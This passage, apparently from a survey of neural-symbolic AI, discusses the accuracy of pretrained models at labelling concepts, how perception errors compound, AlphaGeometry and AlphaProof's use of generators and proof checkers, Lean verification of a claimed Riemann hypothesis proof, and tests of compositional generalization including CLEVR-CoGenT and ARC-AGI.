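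Stein and colleagues respond that the trained systems did better partly because they learned the wrong concepts. Among questions that Scallop answered correctly and a prompted Gemini model did not, Scallop's concepts matched the true ones in only 14% of cases on CLEVR and in none on the family stories. Some of these errors are reasoning shortcuts. In others, the rules are flawed, so only wrong concepts lead to the right answer. A prompted model is not trained on the answers, so it does not learn wrong concepts to make the rules produce them.

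The leaves had no concept labels, so ten people judged Scallop's readings where the two systems disagreed. About 59% of their judgements went against Scallop on the leaf's edge and 60% on its shape. This evidence is weak because there were only 15 images per concept and the judges were not chosen for knowledge of botany. On texture, the judges agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so the photographs may not show texture well enough for anyone to label it.

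A better argument for prompting is that slight noise in the images, too little to make them hard to see, affects it less. The trained systems lost 21 percentage points on formulas and 11 on leaves, while the prompted ones lost 6 on each. A network trained on one collection of images can depend on details that disappear with a different camera.

### How often current models misread simple things

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned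 these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases.

About 58% of the questions included an image, so an image question was at least about twice as likely to go wrong as a text question. The error rates don't apply to ordinary images, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, but they can help in choosing concepts. For example, "is there a mug?" is probably safer than "how many mugs are there?", especially when some are partly hidden.

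*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports low model accuracy on tasks that require systematic scanning, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%. Both models now have successors, but a designer should still test a pretrained model on any concept that involves tracing a line or counting regions before relying on its labels.

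Asking a model again, or asking several models, is of limited help. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test by Kelly and colleagues, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% when allowed four. Different models also make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person faces the camera but looks to the left. Four leading models each answered, three times out of three, that the person was looking at the observer. A vote among those models would have unanimously returned the wrong label, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

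More computation when answering doesn't help much with perception either. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual perception, and from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions. A designer might save money by using low effort to read concepts and high effort for translation, after checking that the chosen model behaves the same way.

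### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on ten concept readings, each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy of each reading | 5 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
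| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Translation adds another step that can fail. If each of ten readings is right 98% of the time and the translator is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right about 78% of the time.

Errors are not always independent. If all ten readings always failed together, for example because the image was blurred, they would all be right 98% of the time. If no two errors fell on the same input, all ten would be right 80% of the time. The true value lies between these limits, and assuming independence gives an estimate near the lower one.

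Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that treating errors as independent can be a fair approximation. They arranged their questions in groups of four close variants. If errors within a group were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's average results on single questions imply that it would get every question in a group right on four tries each 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%. But those questions mostly involved different images, and several readings of one bad image are more likely to fail together.

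The rules also determine which errors matter. A rule that stops the car for any of ten hazards is sensitive to false alarms. On an empty road, a 2% false alarm rate for each hazard would stop the car needlessly in 18% of images.

### Deciding whether to use the model's labels

A designer can find out fairly cheaply whether a pretrained model is good enough for a particular system.

1. **Name the concepts.** List each concept with its permitted values and a definition that covers borderline cases, such as whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian. Ask two people to label the same small set of inputs. If they often disagree, as the judges did about leaf texture, redefine the concept or drop it.
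2. **Prompt the model.** Give it the permitted values and a few labelled examples, and let it answer "unclear". Then fix the wording and the model version, since changing either can change the errors.
3. **Check a hand-labelled sample.** Use inputs that played no part in writing the prompt, and have two people label them. People make mistakes too: in the test by Kelly and colleagues, individual people got 90.8% of the final set of questions they were given right.
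4. **Estimate the errors.** Count false alarms and misses separately for each concept. If 100 readings contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 readings without an error to show that the rate is below 1%. Then run the rules on the sample to see how many final answers are wrong.
5. **Use, retrain or reject.** Use the model if even the pessimistic estimate is acceptable. If most errors come from a few concepts, label more examples of those and retrain. Reject the model if its errors are dangerous and the sample is too small to rule them out.

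A small sample may not settle the question. If 2 of 100 readings are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The chance that ten independent readings are all correct could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 98%.

Stein and colleagues regard fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on new examples, as a middle course between prompting and training from scratch, and one that will often be better than prompting. They also see merit in using a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. People supplied about 336,000 concept labels for the training frames of the driving dataset BDD-OIA. A model that was right 98% of the time would make about 6,700 mistakes in producing that many labels. A small network can tolerate many scattered mistakes, but if the large model always misses pedestrians in dark clothing,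 the small one will probably learn to miss them too.

### Where the data costs go

Prompting shifts most of the need for data to pretraining. VisProg involved no new training, but the model it used to answer simple questions about images had already been trained on a large collection of labelled questions. Surís and colleagues attribute part of ViperGPT's success to Codex's training on the vast amount of Python code on the internet.

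Using a pretrained model saves an individual designer money because thousands of users share the cost of pretraining. Mao and colleagues describe labelling for visual and physical reasoning as labour-intensive and sometimes too costly to be feasible, so even a partial saving can make a project possible. The designer still has to pay for a labelled test sample and for running a large model on every input, where a small trained network might have been enough.

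The saving also depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the new task. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that training may still be necessary in specialized domains that pretraining does not cover. On their leaf task, the closest of the five to such a domain, prompting scored 31 points lower than training. Experts often have to label medical images, and privacy rules keep many of these images off the internet. Specialized pretraining can help. Mättas and colleagues report that language models trained on biomedical text match or beat general ones on biomedical tests. But this only shifts the work to another organization, which has to assemble the specialized data.

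Factories face a similar problem on a smaller scale. A general model has probably been trained on many photographs of welds, but few from one plant's camera with the porosity marked. A single manufacturer may also have too few users to spread the cost of pretraining a model for its own defects.

Pretrained models help least with rare events, because even checking the model requires a lot of data. If a pedestrian appears in 1% of a car's images, a model that always outputs "no pedestrian" is right 99% of the time. A random sample of 300 images would contain about three with pedestrians, far too few to measure how many the model misses. To collect 300 images with pedestrians, a person would have to look through about 30,000. The model can't select the images, because it would leave out the pedestrians it misses, which the check has to find.

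## Generating training data with the symbolic part

Exact rules can supply training labels in two ways. A *generator* makes examples whose answers are known from the start. For example, pedestrians are rare in images from a car's camera, but a program that draws street scenes can put one in every image and record its exact position. A *checker* accepts or rejects a network's attempt at a problem.

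A program can generate Sudoku puzzles by filling in a valid grid, erasing some cells and keeping the full grid as the label. To check a solution, a program only has to test each row, column and box. The generator always produces correct examples, but only of the kinds of puzzle it can make. The checker works on any puzzle, even one nobody has solved, but the network has no correct solution to learn from until an attempt passes.

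Checkers also differ in strictness. NS-VQA's question parser earned a reward whenever its program gave the right answer, even by luck. A proof checker tests every step, so guessing the right conclusion is not enough.

### AlphaGeometry: making the problem from its solution

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems in plane geometry. They tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. The hard step in such problems is often an *auxiliary construction*, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention but the proof needs. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and few human proofs are machine-readable.

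Trinh and colleagues therefore generated their own examples. One of their illustrations ends with the fact that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a single point. A program could arrive at this fact as follows.

1. **Sample premises.** The program builds a random diagram, one object at a time, which avoids contradictory premises. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC, then a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It adds D, where the line BH meets AC, and E, where the line CH meets AB. It also adds M, the midpoint of AB.
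2. **Deduce consequences.** A symbolic engine applies geometric rules, and algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until nothing new follows. The angles at D and E are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle and A, E, H and D on another. Comparing angles in the two circles shows that AH is perpendicular to BC.
3. **Trace back the proof.** The program works backwards from this conclusion to the premises it depends on. It drops M, which played no part.
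4. **Separate the constructions.** The conclusion mentions only A, H, B and C, and those four points can be drawn without D and E. The program therefore moves D and E from the problem to the solution. The problem now gives only the triangle and H, and the solution begins by constructing D and E.
5. **Train the network.** A language model learns to write the solution, given the premises and the conclusion.

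The finished problem is hard because it omits D and E. The program drew them at the start, so it never had to find them.

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for three days, work that would take a single processor more than 800 years. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included an auxiliary construction. They first trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, on all the proofs, then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

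To solve a new problem, the model and the engine take turns. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof, so the model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, and the engine completes the proof. A useless point would waste search time but couldn't make the proof invalid, because the engine makes every deduction.

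The test consisted of 30 IMO problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With five times as much training data, the system solved four more problems. Training on ordinary deductions also raised the total by four, probably because a useful construction is one that the engine can use in its deductions.

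Later work makes it less clear how much the trained model contributed. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the 30 problems with purely symbolic methods, and 27 by adding AlphaGeometry's solutions. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a system adding points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and one using hand-made heuristics solved 28. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not prove that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than adding points at random. But a good engine and enough search can evidently solve most of the problems on this test without a trained model.

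The successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first system, as Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Much of the improvement came from people extending the formal language to cover 88% of the problems, up from 66%. The first system solved about 82% of the problems its language could express. At that rate, extending the formal language alone would have raised the total to about 72%, and the stronger language model, engine and search would account for the other 12 points.

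### AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker

AlphaGeometry's engine can derive theorems, but no engine does this well for mathematics as a whole. A program that checks proofs is easier to build. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small core program called the *kernel* checks every step. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems. People usually build a Lean proof from *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved. For example, to prove "Q and P" from "P and Q", one tactic splits the goal into Q and P, each of which follows from the assumption.

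*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which trains a network to choose tactics. The network has three billion parameters and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and follows the most promising results. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longer branch counts towards the length of the proof. If the branches need three and five steps, the total is six, including the split. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

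The main training loop has four steps.

1. A language model translates about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
2. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether the network should try to prove or disprove it. It allows more search after failures, and gives low priority to statements that the network has mastered or that have long resisted it.
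3. Lean checks each step of the attempt.
4. The network trains on the tactics from successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with a tenth from human proofs. The system discards failed attempts.

The translations don't have to be faithful to be useful for training. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a bad one in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless Lean version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The network can still learn from disproving it.

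AlphaProof still needed human data. The network first trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start training the translator.

It also needed a great deal of computation. Translating the problems into 80 million statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the main training loop, in which the system learned to solve them, took another 80,000. One chip would need almost 500 years for both. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

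The table gives the share of problems solved on two tests that AlphaProof had not trained on. The first has 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and the second has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

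The last two rows include extra training for each problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof runs its training loop on those. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the IMO test alone took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training loop.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI result at the level of a silver medallist. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, which took more than a day for one problem. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of computation, far longer than contestants have.

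### What a checked proof establishes

Proof checkers now handle results far beyond school competitions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it over months of work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

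The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct, after answering four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any such code.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
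| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's kernel |

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, such as an earlier bug in Lean, mentioned in Buzzard's post, that affected the soundness of its checking. For two of the checkers, there is also a formal guarantee that no false proof will pass, provided that set theory itself is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code adds no other axioms to prove them.

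Only people can answer the first question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to make it easier to prove. Other cases offer less assurance. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these does not state the main theorem of its accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily assume so.

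A formal statement can also be hard to read. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

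The grounding problem also arises with Lean, which cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended, just as DeepProbLog cannot check that "red light" stands for red lights. The problem is easier to handle for theorems, because experts can read a theorem's statement once, whereas a concept extractor has to ground its symbols correctly in every new image.

Passing a checker doesn't make a proof understandable either. With the help of AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof. The draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that it expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous".

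### When the method works

Generators and checkers can replace human labels if the rules are complete, checking is cheap and attempts sometimes succeed.

The rules have to cover everything that matters to the answer. Mathlib lacked much of the geometry used at the IMO, so AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem instead of AlphaProof. Combinatorics is also hard to express formally. In a test on IMO problems, AlphaProof's translator got 33% of combinatorics problems right, compared with 81% of algebra problems. AlphaProof solved 20% of combinatorics problems and 73% of algebra problems. Combinatorics problems may be harder to solve, but imperfect translations also give the network worse material to practise on. Trinh and colleagues list four things a designer must build to use AlphaGeometry's method in a new field: a formal representation of the field's objects, a sampler of random premises,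 a deduction engine and a way to trace its deductions back.

Checking a solution has to take much less work than finding one, because a network may need millions of attempts. Proofs meet this condition very well. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof, which had taken months to find. The condition is harder to meet in a factory, where someone has to make a weld and inspect it to check whether a slower electrode prevents porosity.

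Finally, some attempts must succeed, since AlphaProof learns nothing from the others. A thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success if one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, but only a 0.1% chance if one in a million does. Human proofs give AlphaProof a starting point well above random guessing, and easier variants of a hard problem raise the success rate further. The Concept Learner's early lessons, with few objects and short questions, served the same purpose.

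### Why rendered images are a harder case

A program that renders images can generate training data with every object labeled exactly, as CLEVR's did. It can also produce rare events on request, so a designer who needs 300 images of pedestrians in dark clothing can render them instead of searching tens of thousands of photographs. The labels don't depend on a successful attempt to solve a problem, because each answer is set before the program draws the image.

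But the rules fully describe only the rendered world. CLEVR's program covers three shapes and two materials under controlled lighting. No set of rules describes every coat, shadow, reflection and smudge on the lens that will appear in a car's camera images. A network trained on rendered images can also depend on details that only the renderer produces.

There is also no checker for photographs. A program that could confirm that a photograph shows a red light would itself be a concept extractor and would make its own errors. The rules can reject only readings that contradict them, and most wrong readings are consistent with the rules.

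AlphaGeometry did not face this problem, because its random theorems used the same formal language and obeyed the same rules as olympiad problems. Unlike a rendered pedestrian, which only resembles a real one, a point in a random diagram is exactly the same kind of thing as a point in an olympiad problem. The training therefore transferred, even though the random theorems were rarely symmetrical, only about 0.05% of their proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test, and none of the 30 test problems appeared among them.

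Training on generated questions worked less well for questions that people wrote. NS-VQA was far less accurate on these than on CLEVR's template questions, and more labels from the templates did not help.

For images, the systems described so far give only indirect evidence of how much accuracy is lost between rendered scenes and photographs. The Concept Learner's advantage on CLEVR did not carry over to photographs, even when it was trained on them, and DINOv2 lost accuracy between two collections of real skin photographs. Neither experiment trained a network only on rendered scenes and then tested it on photographs.

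For a particular task, a designer can measure the gap in accuracy between rendered images and photographs by training a network on rendered images, then testing it on new rendered images and on a few hundred labelled photographs. Suppose the network recognizes 98% of pedestrians in the new rendered images and 80% in the photographs. More images from the same renderer would probably not close that gap, because the network already recognizes nearly all the pedestrians in them. The designer would do better to vary the clothing, lighting and camera settings in the renderer, or to add labelled photographs of the pedestrians that the network missed.

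## Testing the gains claimed for reasoning and composition

*Compositional generalization* is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. For example, someone who has seen red cubes and blue cylinders can recognize a blue cube at first sight. Advocates of neural-symbolic systems often give this ability as a reason to use rules. An ordinary test set can't measure it, because its examples contain the same combinations as the training examples. NS-VQA got 99.8% on CLEVR with new images, but its training had already included each kind of object in them hundreds of times.

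### What to change between training and testing

A useful test changes one thing at a time, so that a drop in accuracy has one likely cause.

1. Leave some combinations out of training and test on those. Every part must still appear in training, since no system can recognize a blue cube if it has never seen a cube. CLEVR has 24 pairs of shape and colour, so a designer could train on 16 and test on the other 8.
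2. Lengthen the reasoning. Train on short questions about small scenes, then test on long questions about large ones.
3. Keep the inputs and change the rules. A symbolic program needs only an edit, while a network that maps images straight to answers has to train again. This change can also expose a reasoning shortcut. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a network that swaps every digit with the one five places away reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, and still gets the sum right. If the rule changes to multiplication, it returns 5 instead of 0.
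4. Add a concept, such as a new colour, with only a few examples. Test the old concepts again afterwards, because the new training can damage them.

The neural system should get the same data and about the same computation as the neural-symbolic system it is compared with. Equal data is hard to arrange, because a hand-written rule is also information. One solution is to use the rules to generate extra training examples for the neural system until its accuracy stops rising. The designer should also compare the systems at several training set sizes, since the neural-symbolic system may be far more accurate with a few thousand examples but only equally accurate with a million.

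### When colour gives away the shape

CLEVR-CoGenT is a version of CLEVR for the first of these tests. In the training images, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of test images swaps the two groups of colours. Spheres can be any colour in both sets.

In 2018, Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on the first set and tested it on both. They compared it with several neural systems, including TbD, IEP and FiLM. TbD and IEP turn a question into a program but use neural networks to carry out the steps, while FiLM has no explicit program.

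| System | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| NS-VQA with greyscale input for shape | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| NS-VQA with a scene parser trained on all pairings | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The system with the most explicit rules did worst on the new pairings. Yi and colleagues traced the problem to the network that recognizes attributes, which had learned to infer shape from colour. Every grey object in the training images was a sphere or a cube, so the network didn't need to detect corners to identify a grey cube. As a result, it misclassified grey cylinders as cubes.

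More labels of the same kind would not have helped. The network had a correct shape label for every object, but colour predicted those labels perfectly for cubes and cylinders. A detector with one class for each combination of shape, colour and material, like the 48-class one NS-VQA used on CLEVR, would also have no training examples for sixteen of its classes, such as "red rubber cube".

The question parser and the executor did not cause the errors. With a scene parser trained on all the pairings, they reached 99.7%, even though the question parser had trained only on questions about the familiar ones. The program "keep the cubes, then keep the red ones" is valid whether or not the network was trained on red cubes. But both filters rely on the network's table, and if the network used colour to fill in the shape column, the two columns are not independent. Composable rules therefore do not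 ensure that perception will generalise to new combinations. They can even make a perception error more harmful, because the executor has only the table, while a neural system can still use other clues in the image.

Yi and colleagues fixed the problem without using any images of the new pairings. They trained a separate network to recognize shape from greyscale images, so it had to use the outline and shading. This worked because they knew that colour was the cue to remove. A designer can't do the same for a weld-inspection network without knowing that it has learned to recognize porosity from the lighting in one workshop.

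Training on the new pairings also helps, but it can cause errors on the familiar ones. After further training on 1,000 labelled images of only the new pairings, NS-VQA's accuracy rose to 98.9% on those pairings but fell to 64.9% on the familiar ones. Mixing those images with 4,000 of the familiar pairings gave at least 99% on both. TbD, after further training on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions about the new pairings, reached 96.3% on them and kept 96.9% on the familiar ones. The two systems differed less in the amount of labelling than in the number of images, since 1,000 fully labelled CLEVR images contain roughly 26,000 attribute values.

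Mao and colleagues found in 2019 that the Concept Learner also inferred shape from colour when it learned its concepts from the biased images alone. They got 98.9% on the new pairings by starting with a pretrained network for each attribute and keeping those networks fixed while the system learned the concepts. If the pretraining images included cubes of every colour, those networks had already seen the supposedly new pairings.

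### Larger scenes and longer questions

The Concept Learner did much better when the parts stayed the same and only their number grew. Mao and colleagues trained it on scenes with fewer than six objects and questions with programs less than five levels deep, then removed each limit in turn.

| System | Small scenes, short questions | Longer questions | Larger scenes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
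| Concept Learner | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| IEP | 96.1% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| MAC | 97.3% | – | 92.9% | – |

The symbolic executor explains this stability. A filter applies the same operation to each object, so it works as well on ten objects as on five, and a ten-step program uses the same functions as a four-step one. The concept extractor also processes one object at a time, and each object in a crowded scene looks much like one in a sparse scene.

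The Concept Learner, TbD and IEP all used question parsers that had already trained on the full dataset, including the long questions. The experiment therefore measured whether a system could carry out a long program, but not whether it could work out the program from an unfamiliar kind of long question. Mao and colleagues also removed questions that required counting more than six objects, because the neural systems could not count arbitrarily large sets. This made the comparison more favorable to those systems.

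The Concept Learner's advantage was smaller when a new concept was added. It scored 93.9% in the test with purple objects, about five points above the neural systems but about five points below its usual accuracy. It can therefore learn a new colour from a few examples, but needs more to reach that level.

### Using the same concepts for another task

If concepts such as "cylinder" and "right of" are well grounded, they should be useful for more than answering questions. Mao and colleagues tested this by having the system decide whether captions such as "There is a big yellow cylinder in front of a gray object" were true of an image. They kept the learned visual concepts and trained only a new parser, which turned captions into a slightly different kind of program. The Concept Learner was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a standard neural network for matching images and text.

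TbD and IEP could do only part of this task because their programs came from CLEVR's questions, which always refer to one particular object. They couldn't handle a caption about "a gray object" in a scene with several. On captions without this ambiguity, TbD scored 97.0%, the Concept Learner 96.9% and IEP 95.5%, so explicit concepts did not make the answers more accurate here. They did make it possible to write a new kind of program without retraining the vision part.

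In their 2025 overview, Mao and colleagues describe similar reuse in robotics. One system reuses visual concepts learned from images and adds movement skills learned by trial and error. Another, FALCON, learns a new concept from one or a few examples, helped by sentences that relate it to known concepts, such as "X is a kind of Y".

According to the same overview, researchers have built these systems in isolation, with one for photographs, one for three-dimensional scenes, one for human motion and one for robot actions, and the systems share little knowledge. Each learns "close to" separately, even though the concept involves distance in all of them. Many also depend on a language of operations that a person defined beforehand. A concept can be used in a new task only if someone has written programs that use it there.

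### Newer tests of composition

CLEVR-CoGenT tests one way of dividing the combinations between training and testing. A thorough test would try many, since a network may handle blue cubes it never saw in training but fail on small spheres it never saw. The number of possible divisions grows extremely fast with the number of attributes, and each one requires training a new model. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, introduced a framework that keeps computation constant. They used it to train more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the built-in assumptions they need to handle new combinations.

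Their remedy, a neural design called Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. It added 16% to the number of parameters, whereas keeping the attributes fully separate would have added 600%. This supports the lesson of the greyscale experiment. The new combinations became easier without a symbolic reasoner because the network's structure kept attributes from interfering with one another.

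*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) compares training on grounding alone, on reasoning alone and on both. The model trained on both did significantly better than the other two, and the study concludes that correct grounding is necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalization. This matters most for systems that learn how to reason. NS-VQA's executor is hand-written, so its ability to compose operations doesn't depend on training.

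Large pretrained models are stronger baselines than the neural systems of 2018. DeepObjectLog scored 30 points higher than a pretrained Qwen model on new combinations of digits, but only DeepObjectLog had been trained on the task. Its lead is at least as much evidence for the value of that training as for the value of rules.

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of work on language and vision, compares seven neural-symbolic systems with purely neural competitors on public benchmarks. The last column shows how many points the neural-symbolic system leads or trails by.

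| Task | Neural-symbolic score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relations between things named in a document | 77.9% | +10.8 |
| Choosing the right time expression in a dialogue | 71.5% | +6.5 |
| Detecting false posts from their text and image | 84.4% | −3.7 |
| Writing replies in a task-based dialogue | 10.6 (overlap with a reference text) | −9.4 |
| Common-sense questions about time | 69.0% | −10.5 |
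| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 67.0% | −10.5 |
| Checking factual claims | 70.3% | −20.0 |

The second result is hard to interpret because the neural-symbolic system was scored on whether its two top-ranked answers were correct, while GPT-3.5 was scored on ordinary accuracy. Without that comparison, the neural-symbolic systems did better in one of six. The comparisons are not matched for data either, and the survey attributes the large deficit in checking claims partly to a small training set. They are still more informative than many tests in the field, because the survey leaves out synthetic datasets made to suit the new methods being evaluated, a trend it criticizes.

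### Puzzles with a new rule every time

The ARC-AGI puzzles require the system to find the rules, which a person has already written in most of these tests. Each puzzle in the first two editions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, but all of them use only basic ideas such as counting, movement and sameness. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle, so it also tests composition.

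Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far a program could get without a neural network. Their solver, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores each candidate on its length and errors combined. This favors a short rule that helps with new grids, such as "move every shape one square to the right", over a list of every pixel in the "after" grids, which makes no errors but is long and doesn't help with a new grid. AlexNot changes and selects candidates over many rounds, as in evolution, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to decide what to try.

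AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 competition. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. According to ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, NVARC relies on synthetic training data and on further training during the test.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Where it was scored | Cost per task |
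|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public tasks | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | private tasks | about $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard | – |
| Fields Model, 2026 winner | 91.25% | private tasks | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own test | – |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports NVARC's score, and Faisal (2026) reports the winning score for 2026 in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

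The scores come from different sets of tasks. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 technical report*, ARC Prize matched the sets by how hard people found them, so that a score on one should predict a score on another. But a developer can study the public tasks while writing a solver, which could favour AlexNot in particular because people wrote its pattern-matchers. The combined system scored 7.5 points more than NVARC's winning entry, but if the two scores come from different tasks, some of that gap may not be due to AlexNot.

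AlexNot's strongest point is its low cost. At these prices, each solved puzzle costs about $0.0003 with AlexNot and $0.83 with NVARC. A designer could run AlexNot first and send only the unsolved puzzles to a more expensive system. Since AlexNot solves 13% of the puzzles, this would save at most 13% of the expensive system's bill. At equal cost, AlexNot could search more than 5,000 times longer, but it still wouldn't find rules that its language can't express.

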